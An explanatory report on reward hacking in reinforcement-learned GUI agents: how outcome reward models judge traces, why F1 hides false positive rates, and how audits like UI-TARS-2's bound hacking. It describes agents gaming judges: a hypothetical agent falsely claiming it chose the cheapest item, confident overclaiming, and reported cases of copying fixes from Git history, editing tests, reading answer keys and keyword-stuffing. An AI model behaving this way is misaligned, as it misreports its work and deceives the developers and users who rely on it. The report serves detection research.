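# Reward hacking in GUI agents trained by reinforcement learning: checking the outcome reward model and measuring its errors

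## What is an outcome reward model, and when is it being hacked?

An outcome reward model (ORM) is an AI model that reads the record of what a software agent did and judges whether the agent completed its task. Developers use that judgement as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and learns to favour those that earned reward. This report covers agents that use graphical user interfaces (GUIs), the windows, buttons and menus of ordinary software. A GUI agent works much as a person does, taking in the screen as an image and then clicking, typing or scrolling. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the main attraction of GUI agents is the range of software they can use, since other programs can operate much business software only through the screen.

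An ORM makes mistakes, as any model does. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with this inaccuracy, but it is a more specific training failure in which the agent gets better at obtaining the verdict "success" without getting better at the tasks.

### One task, from instruction to update

Suppose a GUI agent is given the instruction "add the cheapest blue kettle to the basket" and a screenshot of a shop's home page. It clicks the search box, types "blue kettle" and gets a screenshot of the results. It sorts them by price, opens the first one, presses the basket button and sees a basket with one item in it. Between actions it writes short notes on what it is doing, and at the end it writes that the kettle is in the basket and stops.

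A trace (many papers say "trajectory") is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task: the instruction, the screenshots, the actions and the agent's written reasoning. The policy is the agent being trained, the model that picks the next action given everything so far. A judge is any model that reads a trace and decides whether the agent completed the task. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a judge whose verdict on the whole trace becomes the reward. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, write this as a function, r̂ = M(I, τ), where I is the instruction, τ is the trace and r̂ is either 0 or 1. Their τ contains only screenshots and actions. Other researchers include the agent's reasoning, which gives the judge more information but also exposes it to the agent's claims about itself.

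The agent usually gets a reward only at the end of a run, which may take 50 to 200 steps, according to Hu and colleagues. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for updating the policy from this single number, has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares the rewards. Suppose the agent attempts the kettle task eight times and the judge accepts two of the attempts. The average reward is 0.25, so each accepted attempt is 0.75 above average and each rejected attempt is 0.25 below. GRPO rescales these differences by their spread, then makes the actions in the accepted attempts more likely and those in the rejected attempts less likely.

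The judge's reason for accepting a run does not affect this arithmetic. If one of the two accepted attempts put the wrong kettle in the basket, training reinforces its actions as strongly as those of the attempt that found the right one.

### Where the 0 or 1 comes from

The most direct source of reward is a script check, a hand-written program that tests the final state of the computer for one task. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, has a separate evaluation function for each task, which fetches files, browser cookies or the state of the interface from the agent's machine. For the kettle, a script would look up the basket in the shop's database and compare the product number with that of the cheapest blue kettle. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (2026) has a very similar example, in which an agent adds a loudspeaker to a shopping cart and a script then reads the cart entry.

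Some tasks end in an answer instead of a changed state. If the user had asked what the cheapest blue kettle costs, a judge could compare the agent's answer with a correct price recorded beforehand. *WebArena* (2023), a benchmark of web tasks, does this partly by exact matching and partly with a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing, such as "2h58min" and "2 hour 58 minutes". This kind of judging is fairly easy because the judge is given the correct answer.

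An ORM has only the trace to judge from, without a script or a reference answer. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), for instance, the judge receives the task and the last five screenshots, and its success-or-failure label is the training reward. In the kettle example, five screenshots might well show the basket but not the price list, in which case the judge cannot tell whether the kettle was the cheapest. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on a GUI agent from ByteDance, describes all three arrangements, with the ORM used for general website tasks.

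Researchers use the weakest evidence mostly because open-ended tasks offer nothing better. Xiong and colleagues describe script checks as precise but laborious to design and hard to extend to such tasks. A script can read the basket on a copy of a shop that the researchers run themselves, but on a live shop they have no access to the database, and a reference price may be out of date within days. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that stored traces leave no live machine for a script to inspect. People could read the traces instead, but Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours of human work on a labelled set of 1,019 traces, while training and evaluation require millions of judgements.

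### The four possible verdicts

The true outcome is whether the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket at the end. The ORM's verdict is a proxy reward, which the developers optimise instead because they cannot observe the true outcome for every run. Comparing the two gives four possible cases, which statisticians arrange in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Judge accepts (reward 1) | Judge rejects (reward 0) |
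|---|---|---|
| **Task completed** | True positive: the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket, and the agent earns its reward. | False negative: the right kettle is in the basket, but a pop-up covers it in the last screenshot. |
| **Task failed** | False positive: a dearer blue kettle is in the basket, and the agent has written that it chose the cheapest. | True negative: the agent gave up on the search page. |

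The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed runs that the judge accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of successful runs that it rejects. Precision, recall and the F1 score combine the same four counts in other ways.

A false negative withholds reward from behavior the developers wanted, which wastes a good run and may discourage that behavior, while a false positive rewards behavior they did not want. Sun and colleagues found that judges produce false positives far more often than false negatives. The typical case is what they call a false success, a failed run in which the agent declares the task complete.

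### Judge error and reward hacking

An inaccurate judge is being hacked only when training moves the policy towards runs that the judge wrongly accepts. An error rate measured before training therefore does not measure hacking, and two hypothetical training runs show how much the error rate and the amount of hacking can differ.

Both start from the same numbers. Out of 100 attempts at shopping tasks like the kettle one, 30 succeed and 70 fail. The judge accepts 27 of the 30 successes and 14 of the 70 failures, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 20%.

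In one of the runs, the 14 false positives are accidents in which the judge guessed wrong because a page loaded slowly or a banner covered a price. The policy cannot cause these accidents, so rewarding them adds noise but does not push it consistently towards any behaviour, while the 27 correctly rewarded attempts all push it towards sorting by price and checking the colour. The other run also has 14 false positives, but nine of them come from ten attempts in which the agent chose the first blue kettle on the page and confidently wrote that it was the cheapest. This habit is easier than comparing prices, and the judge nearly always rewards it.

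| Per 100 attempts | Start of both runs | After training, accidental errors | After training, repeatable habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Successes the judge accepts | 27 | 54 | 18 |
| Failures | 70 | 40 | 80 |
| Failures the judge accepts | 14 | 8 | 72 |
| Share of all runs accepted | 41% | 62% | 90% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 90% |

The judge's weights never change. Its FPR rises from 20% to 90% in the last column because the policy now produces almost only the kind of failure that the judge accepts. Anyone watching only the reward would also prefer the wrong run, since its reward is 90% rather than 62%. This can happen without the policy having any notion of a judge, because ordinary updates reinforce whatever earned reward.

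Something like the last column has happened in practice. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robotics paper, trained a policy on the binary verdicts of a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. The policy collected high reward without ever completing the task. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an older case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the reward model.

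Skalse and colleagues also gave the first formal definition in this area. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The imagined kettle policy and the policy it started from are such a pair, since acceptance rises from 41% to 90% while success falls from 30% to 20%. They show that when every possible policy is considered, including those that act partly at random, the two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. For practical purposes, any imperfect ORM is therefore hackable in this sense. The definition requires only that such a pair of policies exists, so whether a given training run actually moves from the better policy to the worse one has to be checked empirically.

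*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, in practice the policy before optimisation. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Under this definition, a judge that accepted every failure and rejected every success would be broken rather than hacked, even though it would ruin training, because its reward would not meet the correlation requirement.

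Laidlaw and colleagues define the correlation over states and actions, but the idea also applies to verdicts on whole runs. At the start of both kettle runs, the correlation between verdict and truth is about 0.65. After training with accidental errors, it is about 0.71. With the repeatable habit, it drops to exactly zero, because the judge now accepts successes and failures at the same rate, nine in ten.

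Their threshold is arguably too lenient for GUI agents. Suppose true success had risen from 30% to 35% while acceptance rose from 41% to 85%. The policy would still beat its base model, so their definition would not count this as hacking, even though about 39 of the 44 additional accepted runs per 100 would be failures. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) uses a looser definition that covers this case, in which an agent hacks when it gets high reward by exploiting weaknesses in the evaluation instead of doing the intended task.

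In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a language model on maths problems against several judges. They count a loophole as exploited only when the share of wrong answers that pass through it rises above its level at the start of training, so the judge's initial errors do not count. Of two judges they compared, the policy exploited the more accurate one in more of the training runs, so accuracy was a poor guide to exploitation.

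Hacking can also begin later in training, so a clean start doesn't rule it out. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together for a while before the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising.

### Faulty scripts and differing standards

A policy can exploit a script check too. For example, a script might check only whether the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket, on a test shop that still holds the basket from the previous run. An agent that stops immediately then earns a reward of 1, and training will soon produce such an agent. This is reward hacking in the broad sense, and Hu and colleagues warn against treating rule-based rewards as ungameable. However, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line in a script. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) resets the software before each task and runs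 the check both before and after the agent acts, so that a task cannot pass when the agent does nothing. *OS-Helix* (2026) has a model review each script for whether empty, partial, stale or wrong-file states would pass. A learned judge can't be fixed by correcting a line, because its weakness is a tendency spread over millions of weights that shows only in how the judge treats many traces.

Scripts can also contain errors that no policy could exploit. *AgentOccam* (2024) reports that on some WebArena questions about travel times, the benchmark called its answer check incorrectly and so marked every answer wrong, including the reference answer.

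Reasonable people can also disagree about whether an agent succeeded. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that books a table through OpenTable when the user asked for Resy. They assume that most users would accept this, and would accept rounding $5.95 to $6, but would not accept an extra warranty in the order. Sun and colleagues count an answer as a failure if the agent did not obtain or verify it on the machine, even if it is correct. The kettle task is ambiguous too, because it doesn't specify whether "cheapest" includes delivery or whether teal counts as blue. If the judge and the human labeller resolve these ambiguities differently, the confusion matrix will record an error by the judge, even though the two only applied different rules. Some disagreements between judges and scripts may have the same cause.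 Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagree with existing benchmarks' own checks on about a quarter of desktop runs, and the fault can lie with the judge, the script or the task.

A policy can still exploit a difference between the ORM's standard of success and the user's. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reports a shopping run in which the final cart met every requirement of a 15-product order but also held 13 products that nobody had ordered. The run passes if the cart only has to include the wanted goods, and fails if it must contain nothing else. If an ORM with the lenient rule trained the kettle agent, the agent might learn to put every blue kettle on the page into the basket, which guarantees that the cheapest is among them. All of these runs succeed under the ORM's rule, so the FPR is zero, but by the standard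 of a customer who wanted one kettle, the policy has hacked its reward. The people who label the traces therefore have to agree on what counts as success before they can count errors.

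## Can people find reward hacking by reading an agent's runs?

The most direct way to look for reward hacking is to read runs that earned a reward and check whether the agent did the task. ByteDance did this for its GUI agent UI-TARS-2 in September 2025 and found little wrong. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ByteDance published almost nothing about its method and even careful readers miss a good share of the failures.

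### ByteDance's inspection of UI-TARS-2

According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, ByteDance trained the agent on three kinds of task, each with its own source of reward. In browser games, a script read variables such as the score from the running game. In browsing tasks, the agent had to answer an obscure question by looking at web pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4o compared its answer with a reference. For general tasks on 690 websites, an ORM provided the reward.

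That ORM was UI-TARS-2 itself. For each run, it received the full text history but only the last five screenshots, because more would not fit into its context window (the amount of input a model can take at once). It then scored whether the task had succeeded. ByteDance had prepared the model for this job with specially annotated data and single-turn reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for one response, here presumably a verdict, instead of for a long series of actions. Using the agent's own model as the judge is risky because if UI-TARS-2 overlooks a delivery charge while shopping, it may well overlook the same charge while judging.

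Reward rose steadily on both the browsing tasks and the general website tasks, but it would also rise if the agent were hacking the judge. Scores on outside benchmarks rose too, and ByteDance's team inspected rewards by hand without finding any "substantial signs of reward hacking". ByteDance does not report this result separately for the two kinds of task. The judge for browsing tasks has the correct answer and is harder to fool, so clean browsing runs are weak evidence about the ORM, which scores the general website tasks.

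To measure the problem, the team then had people label 300 GUI agent traces as successes or failures and compared the ORM's judgments with these labels. The ORM reached an F1 score of 83.8, which the team took as a sign of "reasonably strong robustness". The team also found that the ORM had a "relatively high false positive rate", but did not publish it. An F1 of 83.8 is compatible with a wide range of false positive rates. The team argued that training still worked because failed runs contain many correct steps, which also deserve some reward.

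The high false positive rate and the clean inspection are hard to reconcile at first. If the ORM often accepted failed runs, anyone who read a fair number of rewarded runs should have come across some. The word "substantial" allows for the possibility that the readers did, and perhaps they put those runs down to scattered mistakes by the judge instead of a habit the agent had learned. That would be a sensible distinction, but making it requires reading many runs from different points in training.

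### The missing details

ByteDance describes the inspection in only part of one sentence. It does not say how many rewards the team looked at, so readers cannot work out how common a hack could be and still go unnoticed. It also does not say which checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training) the team inspected. Hacking can start late in training, and a sample from early checkpoints would then look clean. ByteDance does not say who read the runs, or whether they judged each run before seeing its reward.

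ByteDance does not report how many of the 300 labelled traces are successes and how many are failures, although precision, and therefore F1, depends on that split. It also does not say which agent produced the traces. If they came from an older model, or from UI-TARS-2 before reinforcement learning, they would not contain any tricks that the agent learned during training, and the score would reflect only how the ORM handles ordinary failures.

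A useful account of an audit can be short. *StraTA* (2026), a paper on a method for training language model agents, describes its own in a few sentences. The StraTA agent judges some of its own steps and earns reward for them, which raises the same worry as UI-TARS-2 judging its own runs. To check for deception, the StraTA team gave 200 runs from each of two environments, ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) and WebShop (a simulated shop), to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and withheld the agent's judgements of itself. GPT-5.5 sorted the runs into "fully reliable", "suspected deception" and "confirmed deception". It put most in the first group and none in "confirmed deception". A model is not an ideal reader for this purpose, but because the paper reports the number of runs and the blinding, other people can at least work out what the result rules out.

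Other developers of GUI agents have described less than ByteDance. In Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026), part of the reward comes from a model that sees only the task and one final screenshot. Ant Group had people check samples of the data for an earlier training stage, but its description of the reward doesn't mention a similar check of the judge's verdicts. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) lists exploitable rewards among the dangers of a crude verifier. To address this, Ant Group breaks each task into points that a model can verify on screen and has several models vote. It claims that voting makes the reward less susceptible to hacking, but its account of the verification method doesn't include an inspection of rewarded runs to test this.

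### Are agent tasks easier to judge than text?

ByteDance's team suggests a possible reason it found so little reward hacking. Judges of ordinary text generation are known to be hackable, but an agent's task completion may be "defined more concretely and evaluated more objectively".

Success in a GUI task can be easier to judge than the quality of an essay because it can depend on a simple fact, such as whether the cheapest blue kettle is in the basket. ByteDance also selected for such tasks by having models draft instructions for each website and then refining them for clarity, objectivity and verifiability. The ORM might have made more errors on vaguer requests from real users.

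But the same report classifies the general website tasks as "non-verifiable". A definite end state makes judging easier only if the judge can observe it, such as a settings switch visible in the last screenshot. In the kettle example, the ORM's input may include neither the price list nor the shop's database.

The ORM also reads everything the agent wrote, so the problem of judging text returns. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a study of agents that report more than they did, cites two results on human feedback. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that an assertive tone can make an answer appear more factual without making it so, and Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make models better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. An agent that learns to end every run with a confident summary exploits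 the same weakness with very little effort. The overclaiming study also notes that on easy tasks, doing the work and reporting it coincide, so training on easy tasks may never distinguish an agent that aims to complete them from one that aims to look as if it had.

People also sometimes disagree about whether an agent completed its task. When Rosset and colleagues had two annotators independently judge each of 106 web runs, the two disagreed on the outcome of 22. They also had an expert re-read 30 runs that annotators had marked as successes in AgentRewardBench, a collection of web agent traces, and the expert counted 8 as failures. One of the 8 is easy to recognize as a failure once someone points it out. The task was to find the item on a page whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose a mattress listing whose picture was a phone screenshot.

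### How much a clean sample rules out

If a share p of all runs are hacks and someone reads n runs chosen at random, the chance that none of them is a hack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The useful value of p makes this chance 5%, because with any larger share, the sample would include a hack at least 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p is about 3/n.

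If n randomly chosen runs contain no hacks, the 95% upper bound on the share of hacks is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 100 runs, the bound is 3%, so a training run of 51,200 attempts (for example, 100 updates with 512 attempts each) could still include about 1,500 rewarded hacks.

| Random runs read, none of them a hack | Upper bound on the share of hacks | Hacks this allows among 51,200 runs |
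|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | about 5,100 |
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 300 | 1% | about 500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 150 |

If *StraTA*'s 200 runs per environment were a random sample, the audit puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of confirmed deception in each environment, and the true rate may be zero. *UI-TARS-2* gives no sample size, so we can't calculate a similar bound for it.

The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and that the sample represents the period of interest. An agent that attempts each task eight times will often do much the same thing each time, so 96 runs from 12 tasks contain less information than 96 runs from 96 tasks. Timing can matter even more. Suppose a hack appears only in the last fifth of training and makes up 10% of runs there, or 2% of all runs. A reader who draws 100 runs evenly from all of training has a 13% chance of missing it (0.98¹⁰⁰),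 compared with about 0.003% for a reader who draws all 100 from the last fifth (0.9¹⁰⁰).

Readers can skip the runs that the judge rejected, since a hack has to earn a reward. If the judge accepts 41 of 100 runs, a random sample of 100 contains only about 41 accepted runs, and finding no hacks among them puts an upper bound of about 7% on the share of hacks in accepted runs. Finding none in 100 accepted runs lowers that bound to 3%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), a study of agents that pass benchmark tests without earning the pass, uses this design on 3,810 runs, all of which had passed. Model judges did most of the reading. One judge looked for evidence that a pass was illegitimate, a second challenged its finding, and a further model settled any disagreement. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs to validate the procedure. This is a small check for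 so many runs, since even if all 39 verdicts were correct, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

This assumes that readers recognise every hack they see. If they recognise only half, 100 runs in which they find no hack count as only 50, and the upper bound doubles from 3% to 6%.

### What the trace does not contain

A person who reads the trace has much the same evidence as the judge that the agent may have fooled, but can look through more of it. ByteDance's ORM received five screenshots, while a person can scroll back through every screenshot in the run and find the price list. Scrolling back won't help if the agent never opened the price list or if the final state never appeared on the screen.

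The screen often doesn't show the final state. An application may show "saved" just before the server rejects the change. An agent may export a document in the wrong format and close the window, or send an email with an unwanted recipient hidden in a collapsed address field. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), on verifying GUI agents, calls this problem "partial state observability" in judges that only read traces. It applies equally to people who only read traces.

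The remedy is to check the final state of the software as well. Hu and colleagues describe one such approach, ProRe, in which one model writes questions about the final state and a second agent uses the live software to answer them. A person could do the same by opening the shop and looking in the basket, which is easy for one run but would be slow for a thousand. The check also has to happen before anyone resets the environment.

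Where scripts exist, comparing their results with the judge's verdicts can expose a hack without anyone reading the runs. *SeekJudge* (2026), which describes a reward model for desktop agents, reports experiments that ran OSWorld's script checks on every training run alongside the reward model's verdict. When an existing judge called CUAJudge provided the reward, the share of runs it accepted rose by 30.1 percentage points over training, while the share that passed the scripts rose by 5.1. ByteDance could not make this comparison for its general website tasks because it had no scripts for them.

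### Failures that readers overlook

People also miss failures when the decisive evidence is on the screen. An experiment by Rosset and colleagues gives some idea of how often. While testing the Universal Verifier, their judge for web agents, they hired annotators through Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for AI agents. The annotators practised on 10 traces with known answers, then judged 106 traces of Fara-7B, a small Microsoft web agent, with at least two people on each trace.

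Annotators judged the runs in two stages. In the blind stage, an annotator saw the task, the trace and a list of criteria without scores, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. In the informed stage, the same annotator saw the verifier's verdict and reasoning, and said whether they agreed.

Seeing the verifier's output changed 34 of the outcome judgements (16.6%). Of these, 31 went from success to failure and two from failure to success, all in agreement with the verifier. The remaining change went against the verifier.

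Rosset and colleagues also published rates of agreement between the verifier and the annotators' combined labels. From these rates, one can estimate that the annotators counted 29 of the 106 traces as successes in the blind stage and 17 in the informed stage. By their own later judgement, they had wrongly accepted about 12 of the 29. The miss rate is lower, at 13%, when measured against all 89 runs that they finally counted as failures. However, most of those failures were probably easy to spot, whereas a hack is by definition a failure that has already got past one judge.

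The annotators may have simply deferred to the verifier, and the experiment cannot rule this out. It had no group that received deliberately wrong verdicts and no group that took a second look without a verdict, which would have corrected some mistakes by itself. It also looks suspicious that 33 of the 34 changes were to match the verifier's verdict.

Most of the changes went from success to failure, but this does little to show whether the annotators were persuaded or simply deferred to the verifier. According to the same reconstruction, the verifier accepted only 15 of the 106 traces. It rejected 18 traces that the annotators had accepted in the blind stage and accepted only 4 that they had rejected. Most changes would therefore have gone from success to failure in either case.

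The results for those 22 disputed traces suggest that the annotators did not simply defer to the verifier. Of the 18 traces they had accepted, they adopted the verifier's view on about 12 and kept their own on 6. The combined labels for the other 4 did not change. If the annotators had simply deferred, those labels should have changed too, although 4 traces are too few to prove much.

One annotator's written comments are better evidence, because anyone can check them against the screenshots. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. The agent had set all the right filters and sorted by price, so the annotator trusted the result, but a cheaper car was still visible in the list. In a task about UPS parcel points, the agent listed services that sounded normal for UPS but appeared in none of the screenshots. The annotator had filled the gap from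 general knowledge. In a third run, the agent found the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps the user had asked for but never reported them. In the annotator's experience, the error often came in the "last mile", after a mostly correct process.

Most of the 31 changes from success to failure were therefore probably corrections of real oversights, though deference also played an unknown part. The oversights are a problem for detecting reward hacking, because an exploitable judge would also reward runs that look methodical but end wrong. If the agent learned to produce such runs more often, the annotators' first impressions would have improved along with the reward.

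Deference is harder to detect when people see the verdict from the start. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), on training GUI agents to recover from mistakes, compares two judges, and experts were to "double-check the evaluation results". Experts who begin with the verdict are like the Browserbase annotators in the informed stage, but with no blind judgement to compare against, so their agreement with the judge probably overstates its accuracy. ByteDance's inspection may have had the same weakness, since people who inspect rewards normally know what the rewards were.

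### Patterns nobody had thought to count

Reading runs is a poor way to estimate how common hacking is, but a good way to discover kinds of hacking that nobody expected. A script or a second judge tests for what its designers had in mind, but a person who reads thirty runs in a row may notice that the agent keeps doing something odd.

*Maco-RL* (2026), on training agents for several kinds of task, reports clear examples from software engineering, where its researchers found models collecting rewards for code they had not written. On one task, the model copied the official fix from the project's Git history, the stored record of earlier changes. On others, it copied the missing function from a leftover build folder or a second copy of the source code. The researchers then removed the revealing history and the spare copies from the environments, and protected the test files so that an agent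 could not pass by editing the tests.

Such hacks are easy to recognise because the agent has to type a command that reveals them. A GUI agent may instead hack the reward by skipping a step, such as comparing prices. A single run in which it picks the first blue kettle looks like ordinary shopping, and a reader can recognise the habit only by comparing many runs.

Recorded reasoning can reveal reward hacking if someone has a reason to read it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which is about agents that improve themselves using a model's verdicts, describes one that found the expected answers in the test data and referred to them openly in its reasoning. The researchers discovered the hack another way, when cheating runs passed a broken test case that no agent could pass without cheating. They also saw an automatic optimiser exploit a judge that gave too much weight to certain keywords.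 It rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation included a stock paragraph full of those words. The judge's scores rose, but the agent's precision at finding defects, its actual job, did not change.

Developers also learn what is wrong with the judge by reading runs. While building the Universal Verifier with colleagues, Rosset went through the logs of runs that it had misjudged. The verifier had failed many runs for minor faults, such as inferring without proof that most Coursera courses can be audited for free. From such cases Rosset drew a general rule that the verifier should separate nitpicks from critical failures, and rules of this kind greatly increased its agreement with human labels. When Rosset and colleagues gave the same job to an AI research agent, it analyzed the logs much less deeply and mostly adjusted thresholds and wording to fix individual cases.

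Once a reader has noticed a pattern, a program can usually count it. If a dozen runs suggest that the shopping agent takes the first blue kettle it sees, a developer can use the stored traces to calculate the share of accepted runs in which the agent neither sorted the results nor scrolled down the list. If that share grows from one checkpoint to the next, the agent is learning the habit.

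## What does an F1 score say about false positives and false negatives?

A judge's F1 score alone doesn't determine its false positive rate (FPR). F1 combines false positives and false negatives into one number and leaves out the failed runs that the judge correctly rejected. ByteDance reported an F1 score of 83.8 (0.838 on the usual scale from 0 to 1) for UI-TARS-2 as a judge. A judge that accepts hardly any failed runs could get that score and, if about 72% of the 300 labelled traces were successes, so could a judge that accepts every run.

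### The formulas

The usual measures all come from the four counts in the confusion matrix: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN).

| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | What share of the successful runs does the judge accept? |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (TP + FN) | What share of the successful runs does it reject? |
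| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | What share of the failed runs does it accept? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | What share of the accepted runs truly succeeded? |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | TN / (TN + FN) | What share of the rejected runs truly failed? |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | How well does the judge pick out successes, leaving aside the failures it correctly rejects? |
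| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − FPR) / 2 | How often is the judge right if successes and failures count equally? |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | How far does the judge's agreement with the labels exceed luck? |

For kappa, agreement is the share of runs on which the judge matches the human label. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the judge accepted the same number of runs at random. If a is the share of runs accepted and p is the base rate (the share that truly succeeded), chance agreement is ap + (1 − a)(1 − p).

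Precision and NPV measure how often a judge's positive and negative verdicts, respectively, are correct. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, ranks judges mainly by these two measures. The team argues that a developer can replace wrongly rejected runs by sampling more, whereas wrongly rewarded runs damage training. For reward hacking, FPR is the more direct measure. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) used it for this purpose because an agent maximising its reward can seek out whatever the reward model wrongly classifies as good.

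FPR is the share of failed runs that were accepted. It is easily confused with 1 − precision, which is the share of accepted runs that failed. Rosset and colleagues report an "FPR" of about 0.27 for AgentRewardBench's human labels, but they divided 8 failures by 30 accepted runs, which gives 1 − precision. Calculating the FPR would also require failures that the annotators had rejected, and the sample contained none.

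F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. Writing precision and recall as counts and simplifying gives the formula in the table, which doesn't include true negatives (TN). Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call this omission "a fatal flaw" when both kinds of error matter.

### Three judges with the same F1

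Suppose three judges read the same 300 traces, of which 150 are successes and 150 are failures.

| | Lenient judge | Middle judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TP | 140 | 126 | 110 |
| FN | 10 | 24 | 40 |
| FP | 44 | 25 | 3 |
| TN | 106 | 125 | 147 |
| **F1** | **0.84** | **0.84** | **0.84** |
| FPR | 29% | 17% | 2% |
| FNR | 7% | 16% | 27% |
| Precision | 76% | 83% | 97% |
| NPV | 91% | 84% | 79% |
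| Balanced accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The lenient judge accepts almost fifteen times as many failed runs as the strict one. If used to assign rewards, the lenient judge would give 24% of them to failed runs, compared with 3% for the strict judge. The difference doesn't appear in F1 because the strict judge also rejects 30 more successful runs, which lowers its score.

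Real judges can also have similar F1 scores but different FPRs. On the 139 successes and 133 failures in *CUARewardBench*, the open model GLM-4.5V, with one of the prompts tested, has an F1 of 0.84 and an FPR of 29%, nearly the same as the lenient judge's. A majority vote of three model-and-prompt combinations also has an F1 of 0.84, but its FPR is 20%. The FPRs differ more between two judges that Rosset and colleagues tested, which have F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.74 and FPRs of 45% and 22%.

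The range of possible FPRs follows from the definition of F1. Solving it for FPR gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × [recall × (2 / F1 − 1) − 1].

If F1 is 0.838 and half the traces are successes, this becomes FPR = 1.387 × recall − 1. Recall can then be anywhere from 72% to 100%, and FPR anywhere from 0% to 39%. The maximum FPR would be 17% if only 30% of the traces were successes, and nearly 100% if 72% were.

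Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead of F1. They simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the aim was to rank five models by how often each showed some behaviour. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy picked the best judge for that purpose 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for choosing by F1.

Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, so a judge with a recall of 71% and an FPR of 7% scores 0.82, the same as the lenient judge with a recall of 93% and an FPR of 29%. In one of Collot and colleagues' examples, balanced accuracy is higher for a judge with an FPR of 15% than for one with an FPR of 8%, because the first has much higher recall. That may be right for comparing models, but a developer who is using the judge to reward a model and is worried about reward hacking could reasonably prefer the one with the lower FPR. Any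 single score involves a decision about how many rejected good runs are as bad as one accepted bad run, so it is better to look at both error rates and make that decision openly.

### A judge that accepts everything

A program that labels every trace a success has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p).

| Base rate | F1 of a judge that accepts everything |
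|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 72% | 0.84 |
| 90% | 0.95 |

On 300 traces with 216 successes, a program that marks every trace as a success has 216 true positives, 84 false positives and no false negatives, so its F1 score is 432 / 516, or 0.84. UI-TARS-2's judge certainly did not do this, since the training reward could not have risen if every run had earned a 1 from the start. But without the base rate of successes, we can't tell how much higher the judge's F1 score of 0.838 is than the score such a program would get on the same traces.

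Plain accuracy can mislead in the opposite way on sets with many failures. In OSReward-Hard, the difficult part of the benchmark by Sun and colleagues, 70% of the examples are failures. The best of the 27 judges they tested reached 69.7% accuracy on it, about the same as a program that always answers "failure". Sun and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which is 50% for any program that always gives the same answer. Kappa is zero for such a program.

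### One judge at four base rates

Precision changes with the base rate even when the judge does not. By the definitions above,

precision = recall × p / [recall × p + FPR × (1 − p)].

The next table keeps the lenient judge's recall at 0.93 and its FPR at 0.29, and varies only how often the agent succeeds.

| Runs that truly succeed | Precision | NPV | F1 | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
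| 10% | 26% | 99% | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 58% | 96% | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 80% | 93% | 72% | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

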